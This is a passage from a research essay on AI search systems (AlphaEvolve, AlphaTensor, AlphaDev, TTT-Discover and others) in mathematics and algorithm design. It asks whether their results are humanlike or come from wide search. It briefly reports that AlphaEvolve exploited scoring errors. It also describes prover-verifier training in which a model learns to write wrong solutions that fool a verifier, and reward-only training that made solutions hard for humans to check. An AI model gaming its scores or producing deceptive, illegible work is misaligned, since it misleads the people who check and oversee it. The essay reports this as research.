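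*y* + *z* + *x*² + *g* and *y* − *z* + *x*² + *g*

are both squares, where *g* = (*p* − 1)/4. For *p* = 5, the squares are 0, 1 and 4.

School algebra is enough to see why this works. Most lines have the form *y* = *ax* + *c*, *z* = *bx* + *e*, where *a* and *b* fix the direction, while *c* and *e* can be chosen freely. Along such a line, the two expressions become

*x*² + (*a* + *b*)*x* + (*c* + *e* + *g*) and *x*² + (*a* − *b*)*x* + (*c* − *e* + *g*).

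For any direction, one can choose *c* and *e* so that these equal (*x* + (*a* + *b*)/2)² and (*x* + (*a* − *b*)/2)². Both are squares at every point, so the whole line lies in the set. Two smaller pieces in the plane *x* = 0 contain lines in the remaining directions.

It is harder to count the points, because the pieces overlap. Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, which worked out that the set has

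*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points and wrote a proof. For *p* = 5 this comes to 53 of the 125 points. The researchers routinely compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes before relying on them. For one construction they wanted complete certainty, so they had AlphaProof turn Deep Think's proof into Lean. This was possible because the proof was long but elementary, and mathlib already contained everything it needed. The gain over the best earlier construction is small, since the first two terms of the formula are the same.

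Deep Think's formulas for four and five dimensions were only approximate, so the researchers could not compare them with exact counts before checking the proofs by hand.

AlphaEvolve produced both the three-dimensional set and the 48-multiplication scheme, but the two have little in common. The set has a short description that covers infinitely many primes, and a reader can see why it contains the lines it needs. The scheme works for one matrix size, and the optimizer that found it was not designed to favor patterns that extend to other sizes.

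### How a construction became Tao's paper

A Nikodym set is a related kind of set, in which every point of the space has a line through it whose other points are all in the set. The aim is again to make the set small, which here means leaving out as many points as possible.

AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated curved surfaces given by high-degree equations, and Deep Think struggled to analyse it. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers on the 67-problem study, got a better result by replacing these surfaces with simpler ones and adding some random choices. His construction leaves out about 2.44*p*² log *p* points, compared with about 2*p*² log *p* when points are chosen at random in a straightforward way. In *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, Tao (2025) describes the final proofs as "completely human generated" and credits AlphaEvolve and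 Deep Think with inspiring the first ideas.

In a second experiment with Nikodym sets, in two dimensions, a small hint helped AlphaEvolve a great deal. For number systems of size *q*, where *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about *q*^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about *q* log *q*, which is far fewer when *q* is large. The researchers then told it that *q*^1.5 was possible, but not how. It improved immediately and eventually found several constructions that matched the known result. Kauers and Moosbauer had received the same kind of hint from AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme.

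### Results from 2026

Other mathematicians have since applied AlphaEvolve to their own problems, including Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a group must be before a certain pattern becomes unavoidable. R(3,13), for example, is the smallest number of people that guarantees there are three who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, improved the lower bounds for nine of these numbers, raising the bound for R(3,13) from 60 to 61 and the bound for R(4,19) from 213 to 219. Researchers had usually written a special search program for every few such results, but AlphaEvolve produced the search programs for all nine.

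People still do the work before and after the search. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a project in algebraic geometry, the mathematicians spent the most time revising the evaluator until a high score reflected what they wanted. Preparation for the 67 problems, by contrast, typically took a few hours. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that people also had to turn patterns in the tested cases into general theorems, because AlphaEvolve did not prove anything.

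AlphaEvolve was used on matrix multiplication again, this time to lower the upper bound on the exponent ω. Every improvement in the previous 40 years had used the laser method, an indirect technique that in its latest form ends in a large optimization problem. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues) lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 by solving a version of this problem with 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000. A human-designed optimizer achieved about 60 per cent of the gain, and AlphaEvolve's changes to it achieved the rest. A month later, OpenAI's first proof lowered the bound by about 700 times as much.

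## Whether search guided by a language model gives more humanlike solutions

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev learned by playing games, while FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use language models trained on human-written code. As one would expect, the language models' results look more humanlike on the surface. The optimizer that AlphaEvolve wrote for matrix multiplication has comments, named variables and techniques familiar to engineers in the field, whereas AlphaTensor's 47 products have no names, comments or recognisable method.

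A search among programs may also favour short, regular ones, as Georgiev and colleagues suggest, but at least part of that preference comes from rules that people wrote. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoTune, a system built on FunSearch. EvoTune gives priority to shorter programs when it chooses which ones to show the model, a rule its designers took from FunSearch. The rule would favour short programs even if something other than a language model had proposed them.

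The case against is that the search selects programs only by score, so clear names and comments give a program no advantage. Surina and colleagues noticed that programs with the same score often differed only in details such as variable names. A readable program can also produce an unreadable object, as AlphaEvolve's optimizer did when it found the table of 48 products. Even a short Python program can be hard to understand, and two experts who tried to read FunSearch's shortest bin-packing rule could not make sense of it.

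### The notation matters too

AlphaTensor produces tables of numbers and AlphaDev produces processor instructions, but FunSearch and AlphaEvolve mostly produce Python, a language designed to be easy to read. Anyone who finds FunSearch's programs more humanlike than AlphaDev's may be reacting to the notation rather than the language model's influence.

| | Proposer trained on human code | Proposer not trained on human code |
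|---|---|---|
| **Python** | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve | FunSearch with handwritten mutations |
| **Numbers, processor instructions or circuits** | AlphaEvolve's chip circuit | AlphaTensor, AlphaDev |

FunSearch and AlphaDev differ on both of the table's variables, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either one. The other two cells hold little evidence. Outsiders cannot examine the circuit in one of them. In the other, the FunSearch experiment that replaced the language model with handwritten mutations tested how large the resulting sets would be, which has no bearing on how the programs read.

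Where people and machines have used the same notation, their results look much more alike. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers is the human benchmark with one instruction left out. Strassen found his seven products himself, and they appear on the page with as little explanation as AlphaTensor's 47. These cases suggest that notation accounts for a good deal of the apparent difference, but there are too few of them to estimate how much.

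A proper test would give a language model and a network trained only by play the same task, score and notation. The language model would write AlphaDev's sorting routines in processor instructions, and the network would write FunSearch's priority functions in Python. Experts would then try to predict what programs with equal scores do, without knowing which system wrote each one. Half the experts would see the programs without comments and with neutral variable names, to separate the effect of comments and names from that of the underlying method.

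The rules of a task can also force an answer into a familiar form. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Most of them require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a decimal. The formula must be a finite expression made of fractions, π, logarithms and other standard ingredients, and a checker rejects answers that contain hard-coded decimals, so any formula that passes is in mathematicians' own notation. Other problems require a set of points or a matrix, and the same language model can answer those with just a table of numbers.

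### Models that learn during the search

Some newer systems come closer to the missing comparison because they keep the task and notation fixed and change what proposes the solutions. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve change only the language model's prompts during the search, not the model, while the newer systems also train the model on its own attempts with reinforcement learning. If a model writes readable code because it learned from people, rewarding it only for the score might gradually make its code less readable.

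After every 3,200 attempts, EvoTune compares programs that the model wrote from the same prompt and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Surina and colleagues tested it with three small models on three tasks, and on average the trained models found better programs than the untrained ones. With one of the models, the 50 best bin-packing rules used 3.12 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.60 per cent without training. The researchers compared the programs' scores and variety, but not how easy they are to read.

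Trained models produced the best programs for bin packing and for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The programs are full of fluent English, but the names in them often do not match the code.

| Label in the code | What the code computes |
|---|---|
| "time influence" (bin packing) | the sine of a hundredth of the bin's position in the list |
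| "temporal diversity" (bin packing) | a number that shrinks along the list of bins |
| "local connectivity" (travelling salesman) | a city's average distance from the others |
| "node importance" (travelling salesman) | the same distances, added up instead of averaged |
| "Gaussian decay" (travelling salesman) | a curve that is not Gaussian and rises with distance |

The bin-packing function receives only the item's size and the free space in each bin. It has no record of earlier choices, although it is described as using "real-time adaptive learning and forecasting". Its last step multiplies every bin's score by the same number, which cannot change which bin scores highest. Several of its 16 adjustable settings seem to have no effect. The program looks more human than FunSearch's bare formula, but it could well take longer to understand, because a reader first has to discover that the labels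 are wrong.

Training may not have caused this. The models were very small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the prompt asked for "innovative variations", which probably explains why one of the settings is called "innovation factor". There are no equally good programs from the untrained models to compare with these, so we can't tell whether training made the labels worse.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, ran trained and untrained versions of the same models from the same starting programs. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The larger model's best totals were 2.635986 with training and 2.635983 without. They note that solutions with such close scores, and the programs behind them, "may differ noticeably", but they did not test which programs people find easier to follow.

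ThetaEvolve's best packing is asymmetric, whereas AlphaEvolve's is symmetric. The asymmetry doesn't require training the model, since another system, ShinkaEvolve, found almost the same arrangement without training its models. On another problem, ThetaEvolve's larger model constructed a much more complicated function than its smaller one did from the same starting program and prompt, and the more complicated function scored better.

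Some of the largest objects came from a system called TTT-Discover. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained an open OpenAI model on one problem at a time, for about $500 per run. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average score, but they gave extra weight to the best attempts because one record-setting solution is enough.

One of their problems was Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of the first group and a member of the second occurs too often. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, from 1 − 3 and 2 − 4. The groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} are better because each difference occurs only once. For large *n*, researchers describe a split by a step function, whose heights give the share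 of numbers in each stretch that go into the first group.

The best step function by a person had 51 pieces, AlphaEvolve's had 95 and TTT-Discover's had 600. On the problem of a function combined with a sliding copy of itself, TTT-Discover used 30,000 pieces, compared with AlphaEvolve's 1,319. These functions set new records, but nobody could understand a list of 30,000 heights as a design. TTT-Discover's training of its model may not be the cause of the high counts, since AlphaEvolve does not train its model and used 50,000 pieces on a related problem. A function with more pieces can follow the best possible shape more closely, so rewarding only the score encourages more pieces, whatever proposes the functions.

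The code that produced these objects is more familiar. Much of the progress on the sliding-copy problem came from using linear programming, a standard optimization method, in a way that mathematicians had already published. For packing circles, TTT-Discover's program starts from a simple grid, while ShinkaEvolve's needs a more elaborate random search to find its starting arrangement.

TTT-Discover also wrote programs for graphics chips. On one type of chip, its best program completed a competition task in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. The competition's organisers reviewed the program and found its strategy "similar to the current best human solutions, but executed on better". The program merges small operations to reduce memory access, stores numbers with less precision and uses the chip maker's library for the large matrix multiplication. The reviewers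 knew where the program came from, so the review was not blind. But they evidently had no trouble explaining how it works, even though the model that wrote it was trained to maximise speed.

### Rewarding only the right answer

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows more directly that this kind of training can damage readability. The OpenAI team trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People hired to check the solutions had 45 seconds for each. They judged the model's solutions reliably before the training, but were slower and made more mistakes after it.

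Kirchner and colleagues' model could write anything that led to the right answer, much as EvoTune's models can choose any names and comments. Code is more constrained in one respect, because every instruction has to run. Kirchner and colleagues also trained their model for thousands of steps, compared with 50 in TTT-Discover and 65 for ThetaEvolve's larger model. The steps are not the same size, but TTT-Discover's code may have stayed familiar partly because its training was short. TTT-Discover and EvoTune also penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Kirchner and colleagues used a weak penalty of this kind, but it did not keep the solutions readable.

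They then added a much smaller model, the verifier, to the training and taught it to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They trained the large model in two roles, rewarding it in one for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and in the other for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. In each new round, the verifier also trained on the latest deceptive solutions, which made it harder to fool.

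By the end of training, people could judge the large model's honest solutions as easily as before, and more of the solutions were correct. But the model got fewer answers right than the version trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The result also depended on using a verifier weaker than the writer. Training with a verifier of the same size produced accurate solutions that people found hard to check, though the researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

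AlphaEvolve's users can already have a language model grade programs for simplicity. If the verifier result also holds for code, a weaker grader might serve human readers better than a strong one. An easier option is to choose the more readable of two programs that perform equally well, as Google did with its scheduling rule.

### A construction that Knuth could prove

A language model can also produce a solution that a person can prove by hand. In *Claude's Cycles*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem he had worked on for several weeks.

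The problem concerns a cube of *m* × *m* × *m* points, each labelled with three numbers *i*, *j* and *k* from 0 to *m* − 1. Three one-way steps lead from every point, each raising a different number by 1, or returning it to 0 if it is already *m* − 1. The task is to divide all the steps among three round trips, each of which visits every point exactly once. For *m* = 3, there are 81 steps to divide into three round trips of 27. Knuth had solved that case, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for sizes 4 to 16, but neither had a general rule.

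Stappers gave the problem to Claude and told it to record its findings after every program it ran. The log lists 31 explorations in about an hour. Simple formulas failed. Simulated annealing (SA), a random search that gradually becomes less random, found solutions for single sizes but no pattern. After the 25th exploration Claude wrote, "SA can find solutions but cannot give a general construction. Need pure math." Claude later went back to one of the SA solutions and found that the choice of step depended on less information than it had seemed to, which led to a rule for every odd *m*.

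The rule uses *s*, the remainder when *i* + *j* + *k* is divided by *m*. For the first of the three tours, it is:

| Value of *s* | Number to raise |
|---|---|
| 0 | *i* if *j* = *m* − 1, otherwise *k* |
| 1 to *m* − 2 | *k* if *i* = *m* − 1, otherwise *j* |
| *m* − 1 | *k* if *i* = 0, otherwise *j* |

Stappers tested Claude's program for every odd *m* from 3 to 101, and Knuth then proved that it always works. The proof begins with the fact that *i* changes only when *s* = 0 and *j* = *m* − 1, so the tour visits all its points with *i* = 0 in one stretch. During that stretch, every *m* steps raise *k* twice and *j* the rest of the time, so *k* has gone up by 2 whenever *s* returns to 0. For *m* = 5, *k* takes all five values at these moments, in the order 3, 0, 2, 4, 1. For *m* = 4, it would take only the values 3 and 1, and the tour would move on with half of these points unvisited. The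 other stretches need similar arguments. Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, soon turned Knuth's proof into one that a computer could check.

Knuth also counted the other rules of this type, in which the choice of step depends only on whether *i*, *j* and *s* are 0, *m* − 1 or in between. Exactly 760 of them work for every odd *m*. He looked at several and found none nicer than Claude's. Maximilian Reitbauer, working with two language models, then found a simpler one that does not use *i*.

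Claude was not running an evolutionary search here. Knuth had asked for one construction that covers every size, which AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode also requires, so neither a high score on a few sizes nor a list of separate solutions would have solved the problem. A short rule could solve it, so the result may be readable as much because of the question as because of the model.

Claude got stuck on even sizes, and the first general program for them came from another language model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Ho Boon Suan, who had obtained the program, tested it on every even size from 8 to 200 and on some larger ones, but told Knuth that it seemed "far more chaotic" to prove by hand. GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof, which Knuth called "apparently flawless". Language models had thus produced a rule for odd sizes that Knuth could prove himself and a program for even sizes that Ho thought too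 tangled to prove by hand. Soon afterwards Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with GPT and Claude together, found a much simpler construction for even sizes, so the problem did not require such a complex program.

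## Whether strange results come from wide search and unusual goals or from a strange way of thinking

The tangled program for the even sizes of Knuth's problem owed its form to the search that found it.

Strange results have at least three possible explanations. A search that tries millions of candidates may find some that people would never consider. The goal may also be unusual. Most programmers care whether colleagues can read their code, but AlphaDev's score covered only correctness and either length or speed. The third and most exciting possibility is that a system has developed a way of thinking about the problem that differs from ours.

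To help separate these explanations, researchers can replace the learned proposer with a simple search that learns nothing from its attempts, such as a program that makes random changes and keeps the improvements.

| If the strangeness comes from | a simple search with the same goal should | and a new goal should |
|---|---|---|
| wide search | find similar results, given enough candidates | make little difference to how strange the results are |
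| an unusual goal | find similar results | change what is strange about them |
| a strange way of thinking | miss the results or find other kinds | leave a recognisable style in place |

If a simple search finds results similar to a learned system's, a strange way of thinking isn't needed to explain them, although the learned system may still have one. If the simple search fails, the learned system has probably learned something useful, but what it learned could be quite ordinary.

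### A random walk between matrix schemes

Matrix multiplication offers the cleanest comparison, because a very simple search method was published within months of AlphaTensor. The search in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) starts from a correct scheme and changes it in ways that keep it correct.

Their basic change, the flip, needs two products that share a factor. Suppose a scheme adds the product *pq* to entry *x* of the answer and the product *pr* to entry *y*. A flip replaces *pq* with *p*(*q* + *r*). Entry *x* now contains an unwanted *pr*, but the scheme computes *pr* anyway, so it can subtract *pr* from *x* while still adding it to *y*. The new scheme is correct and has the same number of multiplications.

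A flip alone saves nothing, but after many flips the scheme may contain the same product twice, once for *x* and once for *y*, and then that product has to be computed only once. Kauers and Moosbauer call this kind of saving a reduction. Their program moves from scheme to scheme by random flips and takes a reduction whenever the current scheme or one of its neighbours allows it. It can make 100 million moves within minutes and uses almost no memory.

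For 2 × 2 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, the walk can reach 272 schemes from the textbook method, counting schemes that differ only by a symmetry as one. Strassen's scheme is among them, eight steps away. For 3 × 3 matrices, more than 95 per cent of walks with 10 million steps went from the textbook's 27 multiplications to 23, matching Laderman's record from 1976. The search is poorly suited to finding Laderman's own scheme, because no flip connects it to any other scheme. A walk could reach it only by a reduction from a scheme with more multiplications.

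For larger matrices, the program kept a pool of up to 20,000 schemes for each number of multiplications and started new walks from randomly chosen members. The table compares the results with AlphaTensor's.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | AlphaTensor | Random walk from the textbook method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 5 | ordinary | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | only 0 and 1 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | only 0 and 1 | 63 | 60 |
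| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | ordinary | 63 | 62 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | ordinary | 76 | 76 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | only 0 and 1 | 96 | 97 |

Equal counts do not prove that the schemes are alike, but the schemes do share one restriction. AlphaTensor's schemes with 47 multiplications work only when 1 + 1 = 0. Kauers and Moosbauer used a random walk to find more than 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications, then tried to convert them to ordinary numbers by a standard method, which extends a solution from remainders modulo 2 to remainders modulo 4, then 8, and so on. Every scheme failed at the first step. The restriction therefore seems to come from the mathematics rather than from AlphaTensor's way of searching.

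AlphaTensor did better than the walk in the last row of the table. It found a scheme with 96 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices, while the walk got no lower than 97 when it started from the textbook method. But when Kauers and Moosbauer started the walk from AlphaTensor's scheme, it found schemes with 95 within seconds, so AlphaTensor had missed an improvement close to its own scheme.

Later researchers improved the walk without adding any learning. It could get stuck in a region with no reductions, so Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima added a "plus" step, which lets the walk leave by making the scheme one multiplication longer. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (2026) credits this step with another record for 5 × 5 matrices. Moosbauer and Poole set further records for 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 matrices in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025),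 where they made the search much smaller by allowing only schemes with a chosen symmetry. Every scheme in their search is symmetric because people required it, whereas very few of AlphaTensor's schemes for 4 × 4 matrices have cyclic symmetry.

Finding these schemes takes knowledge, which mathematicians put into the definition of a step. The walk is random, but every step leads from one correct scheme to another, whereas AlphaTensor has to assemble a correct scheme from nothing. Kauers and Moosbauer also proved that, in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, a flip is the only way to replace exactly two products with two others when a scheme has no reductions.

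### AlphaDev against random search

For sorting, Mankowitz and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, using a version of AlphaDev that replaced the network and tree search with random editing. At each step, this version added an instruction, swapped two or changed part of one. It usually kept the change if that lowered a penalty score based on sorting errors and program length. They tuned it specifically for sorting and gave it at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev.

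| Task | Random search from an empty program | Random search from a good program |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3, 4 or 5 numbers | failed to find the shortest programs | matched AlphaDev |
| Sort up to 3, 4 or 5 numbers | found no solution | found slower programs than AlphaDev |

Random edits to a correct sorting routine, such as a standard sorting network written out in instructions, produced programs as short as AlphaDev's. The edits had to remove only one instruction from the routine for three numbers and none from the routine for four. AlphaDev's success is more impressive because it started from an empty program. But the networks were already available in 2023, so a random search starting from them would have been enough for anyone who wanted shorter sorting routines.

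AlphaDev's win on the second task is harder to interpret because the two searches had different goals. The researchers rewarded AlphaDev for speed. Timing every candidate in the random search was impractical, so that search minimised length, which is a poor guide to speed for these programs, and the researchers timed its results only at the end. The random search may have lost because it minimised length, because it explored poorly, or both. Mankowitz and colleagues suspect poor exploration, but this experiment cannot separate the two causes.

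Ullrich and Hack replaced learning with a few rules of their own. Their program builds sorting routines one instruction at a time and runs each unfinished routine on every possible order of the input. The number of different arrangements left is a rough measure of progress. With three numbers, there are six arrangements at the start, three once the first two positions are sorted, and one when the routine is finished. The program works on the unfinished routines with the fewest arrangements, drops any that have lost one of the numbers, and treats routines as duplicates if they have the same effect.

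| Numbers to sort | Candidates, Ullrich and Hack | Candidates, AlphaDev | Time, Ullrich and Hack | Time, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,000 | 400,000 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 70,000 | 1 million | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 6 million | 6 million | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours |

Ullrich and Hack used an ordinary notebook computer, while AlphaDev used many of Google's specialised chips. These times come from the fastest version of their program, which drops unpromising routines so aggressively that it can lose some of the shortest ones. A more cautious version keeps all 5,602 of the shortest routines for sorting three numbers. Those routines contain only 23 different mixes of instructions, and many are the same routine with the instructions reordered or the registers renamed. That leaves little room for an individual style, because any search that reaches the minimum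 length with these instructions will find one of these routines.

Ullrich and Hack's program, which has no learned component, also found a saving like the swap move in a different set of instructions. This set includes instructions that return the smaller or the larger of two numbers directly. With these, a standard sorting network for three numbers takes nine instructions, not counting loads and stores, and the program found a routine with eight. As in AlphaDev's routine, the last part is no longer a complete compare-and-swap, because earlier steps have already settled some of the order.

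Neri's shorter routines show how much the results depend on which instructions are permitted. His version without jumps relies on special forms of addition and subtraction that AlphaDev could not use, so AlphaDev could not have found it by any method. Neri does not claim to have invented his faster C++ version, which he considers so straightforward that someone had very likely written it before.

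Simple search does not always work, though. Ullrich and Hack tried general-purpose constraint solvers, planning programs and Stoke, an established tool for improving programs by random edits. The best solved the case of three numbers in under a second. But Stoke never found a shortest routine, even from a good start, and none of the methods found a routine for sorting four numbers, even with a week of computing. Finding routines for four or five numbers took either a trained network or people who knew how to recognize progress in sorting.

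### Standard tools on AlphaEvolve's problems

AlphaEvolve set a record for packing 32 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) treated this as a textbook exercise. They wrote inequalities requiring every circle to lie inside the square and the centres of any two circles to be at least as far apart as the sum of their radii, then passed these to two general-purpose solvers, SCIP and FICO Xpress.

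Such a solver first improves many random arrangements by small adjustments. It then divides the possible arrangements into regions, calculates a limit on how good any arrangement in each region can be, and discards the regions that cannot beat the best arrangement found so far. Neither solver used a language model, and nobody wrote a special algorithm for circles. AlphaEvolve's radii added up to 2.93794, and the solvers reached a total of 2.93957. The researchers found it "quite surprising" that standard tools could still improve on such a well-studied problem.

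For packing equal circles into the smallest possible ellipse, the solvers also found arrangements of nine and fifteen circles that differ in form from the previous records rather than just refining them. In the arrangement of fifteen, two circles have room to move, so there are infinitely many equally good versions. This follows from minimising the area of the ellipse, though it might seem odd to someone who expected the best packing to hold every circle in place.

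AlphaEvolve repeatedly exploited errors in scoring, but even this doesn't require cunning. A search that improves only the score will tend to use any gap in the rules that raises it. Solvers, for example, normally accept an answer that breaks a constraint by a tiny amount, such as one part in a million. Berthold and colleagues report that solvers tend to use this allowance to improve the score, for instance by letting circles overlap slightly. Some of the researchers' own improvements were about as small as the allowance, so they tightened the constraints and checked every answer separately.

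Language models sometimes use the same tools. Berthold and colleagues mention an experiment with OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, in which the model eventually called a standard optimizer from a Python library. In such cases the model does not place the circles itself, so much of what is unusual about a packing may come from the optimizer and the problem.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, by Gideoni, Risi and Gal, tests two baselines that keep the language model but drop most of the evolutionary search. One generates many separate programs with the model and picks the best. The other generates programs in batches and gives the model some random earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score. Each run cost $20. The table gives some of the results on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems.

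| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | Separate programs | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bound related to the uncertainty principle | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance between points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
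| Kissing problem in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 438 | 438 |

The batches matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the separate programs did so on two. When different methods stop at the same value to four or more digits, the most likely reason is that the problem, as people have set it up, allows nothing better. The clearest exception is the kissing problem, where AlphaEvolve's result is far ahead. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so its evolutionary search may not be the reason for the gap.

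Gideoni and colleagues found that how people state a problem can matter more than the search method. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound in the first row from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover more functions and be easier to optimize, both baselines and ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate system, reached 0.3482. Hints also matter. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs when the prompt was full of expert advice on packing circles, but in only one of three with a bare prompt.

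Both baselines use a language model, so they cannot show whether the model contributes an unfamiliar way of thinking. The solvers are better evidence, but only for problems that people can write as a list of inequalities.

### Strange designs from mutation and small adjustments

Engineers had seen odd-looking designs from automatic search long before AlphaTensor. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described an experiment with a chip whose cells can be reconnected by software. He used random mutation and selection to arrange 100 cells into a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one. Each candidate circuit ran on the real chip and was scored on its measured output.

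After several thousand generations the circuit worked, although it had no clock, the timing signal that digital designers normally use. Some cells had no connection leading to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. It also performed worse on another part of the chip and at temperatures outside the range in which it had evolved. Human designers avoid relying on the physical quirks of a single chip because they want a circuit to work on every copy. Thompson's score did not include that requirement, and mutation and selection produced a circuit that did not meet it.

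The antenna that NASA flew on its Space Technology 5 satellites in 2006 looks like a bent paper clip. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Lohn and colleagues, 2006) describes how a program mutated instructions for bending wire and a simulation scored the resulting antennas. When the planned orbit changed, the antenna had to send its signal in different directions, so the engineers changed the scoring and had a new shape within about a month. The antenna's shape changed with the goal, as AlphaTensor's schemes did when running time became part of its reward.

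Newer examples use more computation and sometimes neural networks, though the networks do not necessarily propose the designs. In 2024, Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton described radio chips whose metal parts look like random patterns of pixels. An optimizer searched for patterns with the desired behaviour, and a neural network served as the evaluator, predicting how each pattern would behave much faster than a physics simulation could. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand the shapes. This is unsurprising, because engineers usually build such parts from a few standard forms that they can analyse, whereas the optimizer was free to set every pixel.

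In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for designs for gravitational-wave detectors. Their program started with a large grid of possible lasers, mirrors and other components, and repeatedly adjusted the settings to improve the simulated sensitivity. They published 50 designs that outperformed a planned next-generation detector in simulation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work.* (2025) reports that physicists could not at first understand the program's output. After simplifying one design, they found that it sent the light around an extra ring, several kilometres long, before measuring it. The ring reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier, but nobody had built a detector that used it.

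None of these designs came from a proposer that had learned about circuits, antennas or detectors. Someone who saw only the finished objects could easily have thought an alien engineer had made them, so a design's strange form is weak evidence that it came from a strange way of thinking.

### Searching far fewer candidates

The best argument for crediting the learned systems with more than wide search is how few candidates they try. They could not skip so many bad ones without some information about which ones are bad. In the worst case, AlphaDev explored 12 million programs, while the random search explored 31 trillion, more than two million times as many. AlphaEvolve also needs far fewer samples than FunSearch did. Even Davis calls that improvement "remarkable and unexpected" and wants to know how Google DeepMind achieved it. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a language model's edits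 draw on the earlier programs and on expert advice.

These counts exaggerate the difference. The count for AlphaEvolve leaves out the millions of constructions that a single program may try. AlphaDev used up to 512 processors to play its games and trained for up to two days, whereas a step in a flip graph takes almost no computing. A search through a few candidates can therefore take more computing than a search through many.

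A system can also search selectively by using ordinary knowledge. Ullrich and Hack needed fewer candidates than AlphaDev for sorting three and four numbers and about the same for five, and they guided their search mainly by counting the arrangements left to sort. AlphaDev's network may have learned to approximate that count, or it may have learned something else. A language model's selection of promising edits presumably depends heavily on the code in its training data.

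What AlphaTensor learned also seems narrow. According to Davis, DeepMind has conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end because the company could not extend it beyond matrix multiplication. This fits skill at a single game better than a new way of thinking about algorithms, which should be useful for more than one kind of problem.

Mankowitz and colleagues took a small step towards finding out what AlphaDev learned. They mapped the programs that AlphaDev and random searches explored, placing similar programs close together. The random searches filled a dense disc around their starting points, while AlphaDev spread out much more, so the searches looked in different places. But the map is based on correctness, speed, length and the mix of instructions, so it cannot show why AlphaDev preferred one program to another.

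A more direct test would use Ullrich and Hack's count of the arrangements left in an unfinished routine. Researchers could take unfinished routines with the same length and the same count, and have AlphaDev's network predict which will lead to the shortest correct programs. If it did no better than chance, the count would explain most of the network's ability to judge unfinished routines. If it did much better, researchers could look for the rule behind its predictions and show it to sorting programmers. These experts might recognise the rule at once, or learn it and find it useful, as mathematicians did with the pattern in AlphaTensor's schemes for skew-symmetric matrices. If the rule predicted well but experts could not connect it to anything they know, even after long study, that would be much better evidence of an unfamiliar way of thinking than any odd-looking program.

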